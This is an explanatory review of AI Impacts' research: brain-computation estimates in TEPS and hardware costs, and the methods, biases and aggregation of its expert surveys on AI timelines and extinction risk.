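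The disagreement arises partly because nobody knows how the brain represents its computations, so it is unclear what should count as an operation. Grace and Christiano tried measuring communication instead. Neurons communicate over long distances mostly through electrical spikes, which are much easier to count. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, published in May 2015, they also argued that communication might limit the brain's performance. Large computers devote substantial resources to moving data, and by their estimate the brain spends at least a tenth of its energy on it. ScienceAlert's *Your brain is still 30 times more powerful than the best supercomputers* reprinted Grace's remark to *IEEE Spectrum* that a "big pragmatic benefit" was that nobody had done it before, so the result was fairly independent of earlier estimates.

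TEPS, or traversed edges per second, comes from a test for supercomputers. The computer builds a large random network of points and links, then searches outward from a starting point, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain can't take the test, but it is already a network, with neurons as the points and synapses as the links. Grace and Christiano therefore estimated how often signals cross its synapses:

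> brain TEPS = number of synapses × spikes per second
>
> = (1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14

AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance at 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). The record for a computer at the time was about 24 trillion, held by Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. By this measure, the brain was between roughly as powerful as Sequoia and nearly thirty times as powerful.

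AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* also uses Sequoia to estimate the price. The staff found prices for five of the eight best computers on the test and chose Sequoia because the laboratory itself had reported the cost, $250 million. Spread over five years, the hardware cost $5,704 an hour, and electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour added $395. Dividing the total by Sequoia's score gives $0.26 an hour for each billion TEPS, so matching a brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. An iPad 3, also on the list, had exactly the same price per TEPS.

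### What the estimate depends on

Most of the uncertainty in the range comes from how often neurons fire. The high estimate of the firing rate is twenty times the low one, while the two estimates of the number of synapses differ by less than a factor of two. The calculation also uses the average firing rate of neurons in place of the average rate at synapses. If neurons with many synapses fire more often than others, the true figure is higher.

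Other assumptions could move the answer outside the range. Grace and Christiano ignored communication within neurons and assumed that following one link in a computer's network is equivalent to one spike crossing a synapse. One of them expected differences in the information carried to matter by less than a factor of two, but hadn't investigated it. A neuron also has thousands of connections, while a point in the computer's network has about 32. They thought this mattered little because the difficulty of the search depends mainly on the total number of links.

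Their forecast also needed an assumption about how fast TEPS would become cheaper. The test had existed only since 2010, and scores had risen sharply in its first two years as people learned to run it well. The staff therefore looked at eight supercomputers, found that each performed about one or two billion TEPS for every trillion FLOPS, and assumed that the price of TEPS would fall as fast as the price of FLOPS, tenfold every four years. On that basis, *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) forecast that brain-equivalent hardware would cost $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years. AI Impacts' later research found that the price of computing on recent GPUs had fallen more slowly than this.

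The most thorough later review, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), gave this method little weight. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. He wrote that communication estimates might prove informative but that he hadn't vetted them. Relying mainly on models of the brain's mechanisms, he thought 10^15 FLOPS was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

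A reader of AI Impacts' FLOPS page raised the deeper objection that the computing power needed to simulate a system can be a poor guide to how much the system computes. Simulating a few large molecules and the thousands of smaller ones around them takes a powerful computer, but the molecules do no more useful computation than a simple old processor that almost any machine can simulate. This is a serious problem for estimates based on detailed brain emulation, such as Sandberg and Bostrom's, but less of one for Carlsmith, who asked only how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks.

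### Brain-equivalent hardware since 2015

AI Impacts returned to the question with AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017). Using the ratio from the supercomputers, the staff converted the TEPS estimate to between 1 and 34 × 10^16 FLOPS. A person who earns $100 an hour costs about $2.6 million over three years, so hardware would compete with people once that sum bought a brain's worth of FLOPS. The time left is

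> T = log_R(H ÷ C)

where *H* is the FLOPS per dollar required, *C* is the FLOPS per dollar available, and *R* is the factor by which performance per dollar grows each year. The result ran from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. The staff gave a 30% chance that hardware had already reached this level, 45% that it would do so by 2040, and 25% that it would take longer. Much of the range came from uncertainty about current prices, since their estimates of what a dollar bought in 2017 differed by a factor of a hundred. Those estimates imply a cost of between $13 and $43,000 an hour.

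According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, or roughly 88 billion half-precision FLOPS. At that rate, hardware that matches AI Impacts' converted estimate would cost about $110,000 to $3.9 million, or $4 to $150 an hour over three years. Most of the hourly range is below $100, as Grace had forecast it would be at some point between 2022 and 2029. Chips that match Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOPS would cost about $11,000.

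This comparison probably makes the forecast look better than it was. The 2015 price covered a complete supercomputer and its electricity, and the conversion to FLOPS used double-precision scores, while the new price covers only the chips at their peak half-precision speed. If chips have improved more at arithmetic than at moving data, these figures also understate the cost of matching the brain's communication. A commenter on *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance* objected that electricity, data centers and researchers' salaries cost more than the hardware. For Sequoia, electricity was only about 6% of the estimated cost, but the staff had assumed unusually cheap power and left out buildings and salaries.

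### Why hardware prices forecast poorly

Even an exact price for hardware that matches the brain's computing power would leave out most of what determines when AI arrives. Carlsmith pointed out that the price covers running an AI system but not training it, which takes far more computing. Training one image-recognition program took about a billion times as much computation as using it to label one picture. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power became an input to forecasting models designed to account for training.

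Developers can also get more computing by spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which together would increase computation about 5.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for only about a quarter of that growth, and higher spending for the rest. A forecast based only on chip prices, even if it got them exactly right, would therefore have badly underestimated how much computing developers would use.

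Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year for leading models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes their estimate that algorithms contribute about threefold of this, after accounting for competition and cheaper hardware. Over five years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 243-fold and a sixfold gain to nearly 7,800-fold, while chips whose performance per dollar rises 49% a year would improve only about sevenfold.

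The combined effect on prices is larger still. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within eighteen months, a 750-fold drop. Epoch AI's hardware trend would have reduced the cost by less than half over eighteen months. The drop in this example was much faster than average. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. These figures measure how quickly an existing ability becomes cheap, not how soon a new one appears. Gundlach and colleagues noted that much of the recent progress on difficult tests had required more expensive models.

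Researchers still disagree about whether computing or algorithms has contributed more to new AI abilities. Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent gains have come mainly from algorithms. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies' models, Epoch AI's training trend is too steep. Kaplan's evidence comes from only one company, but he has access to figures that outsiders have to estimate.

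Kaplan nonetheless called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to test new algorithms, so cheaper hardware can speed up AI progress even when the final training run uses relatively little computing. AI Impacts' price trends measure how much computing a dollar buys, so they don't capture how many useful ideas researchers find with it.

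## Surveying thousands of AI researchers

AI Impacts also surveys AI researchers to try to capture some of what they have learned from their work, which price trends leave out. Grace led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do various kinds of work, and how good or bad the consequences will be.

The answers about risk have drawn most of the criticism. In January 2024, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the question covered more than extinction, and the answers varied greatly.

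### From invitation to answer

AI Impacts chooses participants by where they publish, so nobody has to judge who counts as an expert. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes this method for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023 the staff collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at any of five AI conferences or in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them and sent each a private link to the survey.

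Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the survey's list of venues omitted the leading conferences on AI and ethics. The results therefore describe authors at general AI venues, who may see the risks differently from specialists in AI's social effects.

The staff first sent an announcement, then tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the staff then offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation, including those initially offered nothing. The main invitations went out on 15 October, four reminders followed, and the survey closed on 24 October. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it linked to earlier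 surveys and named some of the organizers.

To test the questions, the staff had people take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were choosing an answer. The full set would have taken too long for one person, so the software showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of participants. It also randomly assigned different wordings of the same question so that the staff could measure how much the wording affected answers. A typical participant needed about 16 minutes.

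Some questions have few answers because the survey software showed them to only a random subset of participants, not because most people refused to answer. In 2022, 149 of the 738 participants answered one question about extinction and 162 answered another. Using a random subset makes the results noisier but doesn't bias them. The noise mattered little, since both medians were the same in 2023 as in 2022, even though the two questions had 1,321 and 661 answers in 2023. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question that year answered it.

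| Year | Venues | Participants | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, two machine learning conferences | at least 259 | somewhat higher than in 2023 | 5% |
| 2022 | the same two, with a random half of the authors invited | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | the same two, plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

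The 15% response rate excludes 1,607 addresses that didn't work. Including them, the rate was 14%. Expanding to six venues doesn't seem to have changed the results much, because authors from the two original conferences gave answers similar to everyone else's.

The 2024 survey went to tens of thousands of people. Grace wrote in *FAQ*, an October 2025 AI Impacts post on the survey's methods, that its results were "coming soon". AI Impacts had still not published them on its blog by May 2026.

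### The extinction questions

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint that prompted the headlines, give the exact wording of the three extinction questions. Each begins "What probability do you put on", then names a cause, then continues "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version adds a time limit at the end. Participants saw only one version each, with these results in 2023:

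| Cause | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are two to three times the medians because some people gave very high probabilities. For the question about AI advances with no time limit, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of participants answered 19% or more, while half answered 5% or less. Neither the median nor the mean describes a view that most researchers share.

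Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet the version of the question about losing control received a higher mean answer and double the median in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two versions, but the software had divided them at random, and the difference between the 2023 means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Naming a particular danger probably made it easier to imagine.

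Participants also answered a broader question. It told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity:

| Effect of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than before | 10% | 23% |
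| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

In 2023, 68% of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 58% of all participants.

The median probability that participants gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but opinion changed more than this suggests. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of participants who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Many people probably answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while other answers change.

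### What the questions take for granted

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received an invitation in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, participants had to assume for some questions that HLMI will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts.

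He is right about the question with five outcomes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance that it would be extremely bad if it did. That person sees a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, but they have to answer 10% because the question assumes HLMI will exist. The extinction questions don't include this assumption, and their medians are at least as high, so the assumption can't explain the 5% median.

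A broader version of Dietterich's charge is harder to test. Asking thousands of people about extinction may suggest that it is a serious possibility. Grace points out that half of the participants rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She also thinks the question is worth asking because people have often assumed that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have good reason to relax, but the survey is evidence against it.

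Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The one version of the question that names a mechanism, loss of control, got higher answers, so leaving the mechanism out doesn't seem to have inflated the results. But without a specified mechanism, two people who both answered 5% may have been thinking of quite different events.

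Dietterich also doubted that most participants were carrying out a careful risk analysis, and the survey, at about 15 minutes, was too short for one. Grace agrees that the answers are rough and often call for more dedicated analysis. She defends collecting them in the meantime because decisions about whether to rush or regulate a technology already depend on somebody's guess about the future, and these guesses at least come from many well-informed people.

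Some critics are suspicious of AI Impacts' funders, which have included organizations associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the project has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to participants, to reduce the bias that critics worry about. Grace and colleagues have published the full questions and the anonymized answers, so readers can examine the survey without taking her word on motives.

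### The 85% who did not take part

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey like this. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Even so, any claim about AI researchers in general depends on how closely the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. About 1,560 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They make up 58% of those who answered the question, but only about 8% of everyone with a working address.

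People who dropped out of the 2023 survey can't have affected its results much, since 95% of participants finished. AI Impacts considers the worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the question were the least worried participants. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%. This argument is much weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. If the missing 27% were all the least worried, the true median that year would be at about the 31st percentile of the recorded answers.

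The larger concern is bias from people who never started the survey. Those who worry about AI might be more likely to take part. The invitation was kept vague to prevent this, but some recipients could have guessed the subject from the organizers' names. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under various combinations of affiliations and logos, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and none at all. Before further reminders, response rates were 8% or 9% whichever logo was used. They varied more between affiliations, but the variation looked like noise. She was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment, but a strong effect would probably have shown up.

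The staff also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Mitchell had suggested to Scientific American that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email. But senior researchers who did respond gave similar answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all participants. The lowest figure was 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

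The best evidence against the idea that worried researchers were more likely to take part comes from participants who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These people had no obvious reason to volunteer because of AI risk. Only 10.3% of all participants called the subject a particular interest.

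This doesn't rule out the opposite bias, from people who decline the survey because they dislike it, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them said their reasons included wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace doubts that people like this make up even 10% of those who don't respond, and thinks the effect would be small in any case.

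A rough calculation supports her, but only narrowly. Suppose that 10% of non-respondents did not respond for such reasons, that all of them would have answered below 5%, and that everyone else resembles the participants. The share of researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%. If the true proportion of such non-respondents were two in twelve, the share would fall to just under 50%, and the median answer would fall below 5%. Twelve people are far too few to tell which proportion is closer to the truth.

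Surveys by other teams offer a separate check. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML about the same five outcomes. Of the 2,652 people they invited, 524 took part, about 20%, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. That median is lower than in any of AI Impacts' surveys, and the response rate was somewhat higher than in the 2022 or 2023 survey. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36% thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Together, the surveys give stronger support to the claim that many AI researchers take catastrophe seriously than to the exact figure of 5%.

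### What people mean by 5%

All three extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", because Grace wanted to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people were still alive. She concedes in the AI Impacts post that this makes it unclear how much probability participants put on literal extinction. Some evidence suggests that literal extinction was a small part of the total. Several participants commented on other kinds of disaster, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about those.

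The 5% covers permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction, so headlines about AI wiping out humanity misreported it. The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether AI deserves caution, since permanent disempowerment would be terrible too. It matters more for deciding what to do, because a gradual loss of power could have very different causes from a sudden massacre. AI Impacts already tests other wordings on random groups of respondents, and it could ask one such group about extinction only to find out how people divide their 5%.

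The participants may not even have meant anything like 5%. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction in different ways. They gave some of them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. If AI researchers reacted as strongly, an answer of 5% would become something like 1 in 20 million.

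Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they would. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many participants also gave 10% or more, and they can't all have been trying to express a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of such machines, and had presumably come across other small probabilities, gave a median of 9%, higher than those who had thought little. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once.

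Her first two points are good, but they only show that participants didn't have a tiny number in mind when they answered. The experiment suggests that many people have no settled number in mind and produce one that fits how the question is put. The lightning example may also have lowered the answers, so the lower estimates aren't necessarily better. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the average graduate, which probably helps, but the survey's own results show that wording still affects their answers. Giving the lightning prompt to a random half of the participants would test this directly.

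### Asking what worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 replies by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. Only 3.4% of the replies mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

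O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a correction to surveys like AI Impacts', which in their view treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction reveals very little about how researchers' views differ and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This criticism is too harsh, since the answers about extinction varied widely and AI Impacts also asked about many other risks.

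The two surveys recruited people differently:

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from | authors at six AI venues | authors of AI papers on a preprint site |
| Invitations | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | none |
| Reminders | four or more | two |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 | 7,595 |
| Responses in the final data | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Final data as a share of invitations | 14% | 4% |

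O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' rate was about 16% by the same measure. O'Donovan and colleagues' sample is larger, but its size doesn't correct for self-selection, which they expect to some extent. Their invitations did, however, reach well beyond the most prestigious venues.

The category behind the 3.4% is also narrower than AI Impacts' question. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although a permanent loss of control over AI would fit that question well. The three categories add up to at most 8.4%, still a small minority, and to less if some replies were in more than one.

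The two results are compatible because asking people what worries them most doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. Suppose a hundred researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to flood the internet with misinformation. They could all truthfully say that misinformation worries them most, so none would name extinction in the open question, even though their median estimate of its probability would be 5%. Conversely, someone who gives extinction a one in a thousand chance might still worry about it more than anything else.

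People also weigh harms differently. Some multiply how bad an outcome is by how probable it is, so a small chance of extinction can outweigh a near-certainty of something milder. Others worry about harms that are already happening or that they could do something about. People also tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, whereas AI Impacts asks everyone about extinction, including people who would never have thought of it.

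AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which produced the 5% median, also found that researchers were more concerned about misinformation than about a powerful AI system with badly set goals. It asked 1,345 participants to rate how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% calling it a "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. When Grace and colleagues ordered the scenarios by extreme concern alone, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh.

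Neither survey alone shows what researchers want anyone to do. O'Donovan and colleagues write that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, but they had asked about worry, not priorities. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize research on reducing AI's risks, 70% wanted it prioritized more than it was. The examples given included making AI easier to understand as well as long-term existential risk, so participants could support such research for many reasons. Participants were also less alarmed than the extinction results suggest. More than half attributed other people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

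### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Researchers' estimates of the existential risk from AI range from near zero to near certainty, and one possible reason is that some have never come across the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Most invitees were NeurIPS authors, but the sample also included PhD students, some of Field's LinkedIn connections and safety researchers from a fellowship program in Cambridge.

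Field asked respondents how well they knew several terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (−0.30). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

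The correlations are too modest to support Field's conclusion that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. A correlation of −0.30 means familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About one in eleven people in the sample were safety researchers, who both knew the terms and worried about the risks. Their answers would produce some correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else. The same weakness applies to AI Impacts' finding that people who had thought more about the subject gave higher probabilities.

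Field also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the different passages had similar effects. Participants spent only a few minutes on a short excerpt, and only 87 got past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives no sign that explaining the arguments to skeptics would change their minds.

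## Turning survey answers into dates and checking them against events

The most quoted date from AI Impacts' surveys is 2047, the year by which the 2023 survey gives an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It was calculated by combining 1,714 people's answers, and other defensible calculations from the same survey give dates decades later.

Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them answered fixed-probabilities questions, which ask how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answered fixed-years questions, which ask for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last period is 50 years. The 40 began as a mistake in 2016, and the staff kept it so that they could compare surveys.)

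### From three answers to one date

Three pairs leave most years blank, so Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers. For every future year, the curve gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. They use gamma distributions, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, and pick the one whose probabilities have the smallest squared differences from the person's own. Then they average everybody's probabilities for each year *t*:

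> combined probability by year t = (P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + P_N(t)) ÷ N

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose Ann thinks the chance of HLMI will rise steadily from zero today to 100% in 20 years, while Ben thinks the same rise will take 100 years. Ann's probability reaches 50% in 10 years and Ben's in 50 years. The median of their dates is halfway between these, 30 years from now. Averaging their probabilities gives a much earlier date, about 17 years from now, when Ann's probability is 83% and Ben's is 17%. Ann has more influence on this date because her probability rises faster.

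With more people, the median is the view of whoever is in the middle. If Carol thinks the rise will take 200 years, Ben is always in the middle, and the median follows his curve exactly:

| Chance of HLMI | Ann | Ben | Carol | Mean of probabilities | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 33 years | 50 years |
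| 90% | 18 years | 90 years | 180 years | 140 years | 90 years |

The mean reaches 10% sooner than the median because Ann's answer alone can raise it, and it reaches 90% later because Carol's answer keeps it lower.

Averaging the years would not give a useful date, because some people answer "never", which Grace and colleagues enter as 100 million years. For a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the mean answer to the fixed-probabilities question was 784,000 years, and the median was 70 years.

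### Two questions that should have one answer

These are the combined dates from the three published surveys:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The even-odds date for HLMI barely changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier over the same period. These changes are probably more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed almost the same, so any distortion it causes should affect both surveys.

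The wording clearly causes some distortion. HLMI covers every task, while FAOL sets the same standard for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet participants put FAOL 69 years after HLMI in the 2023 survey and 104 years after it in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median chance within twenty years of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

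Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only participants answering the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, but that could explain a gap of seventy years only if they thought disruption very likely. The questions asked just before the FAOL question are a more plausible explanation. Participants first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may have made them notice difficulties they would overlook when reading the phrase "every task".

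This doesn't make the later date more accurate, since thinking about the hardest jobs could also make people too pessimistic. In 2023, participants most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, their own field. AI Impacts could test the explanation by asking a random half of participants the same questions about occupations before the HLMI question.

In the surveys' third, indirect approach, participants say how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area in 2023 would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL, but it only weakly supports the HLMI date because half the areas would still be below human level after 19 years.

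Answers also depend on whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities. In 2023 the combined even-odds date for HLMI was 17 years away among people who answered the fixed-probabilities question and 34 years away among those who answered the fixed-years one. The raw answers show a similar gap, since the median participant asked for a date gave an even chance in 20 years, while the median participant asked about the chance within 20 years said 30%. One possible reason is that a fixed-probabilities question presupposes that the chance will eventually reach 90%, whereas a fixed-years question lets a doubter enter a low number for every year.

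In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found no clear guidance on which of the two kinds of question gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the results. Later surveys used the same method, so the date of 2047 is roughly a compromise between 2040 and 2057.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Tom Adamczewski tried a different set of choices on the 2023 answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, made four changes:

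- He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving the two questions equal weight.
- He combined people by the median instead of the mean.
- He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's points.
- He displayed the range covered by the middle half of participants, where earlier graphs had shown a random selection of individual curves.

The first three changes affect the dates:

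| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for even odds of FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The gamma curves mattered least of the flaws, though they looked like the most obvious one. Replacing all of them hardly changed the combined result, since most of the original fits were acceptable. But a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, and more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

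Pooling the two questions accounts for almost all of the move in the even-odds date from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski kept the questions separate, his other changes left the even-odds dates about where they had been. Using the median had more effect on the early and late dates, as it did for Ann, Ben and Carol. The median matters especially for FAOL, on which participants are polarized. For 2100, one large group puts the chance near zero and another near 100%, so the mean can't reach 80% until a date by which many in the first group also think FAOL is likely. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or probabilities.

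He pooled the questions because readers will remember only one date, and they have been choosing the earlier one, for HLMI. He checked twenty articles that cited the survey, and seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

That is a good reason to stop quoting 2047 alone, but not a reason to believe 2073, because the truth needn't lie between two incompatible answers to nearly the same question. Showing the range of opinion is a clearer improvement, since a single date hides how much participants disagreed. The middle half gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. For a short summary, Adamczewski suggests giving two dates, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

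### The first scorecard

Nobody can check the HLMI date yet, but the surveys also cover narrower tasks, and many of those forecasts can be scored. Participants in 2016 gave dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and proving theorems. The later surveys repeated all 32, and the 2023 survey added seven. A task counts as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

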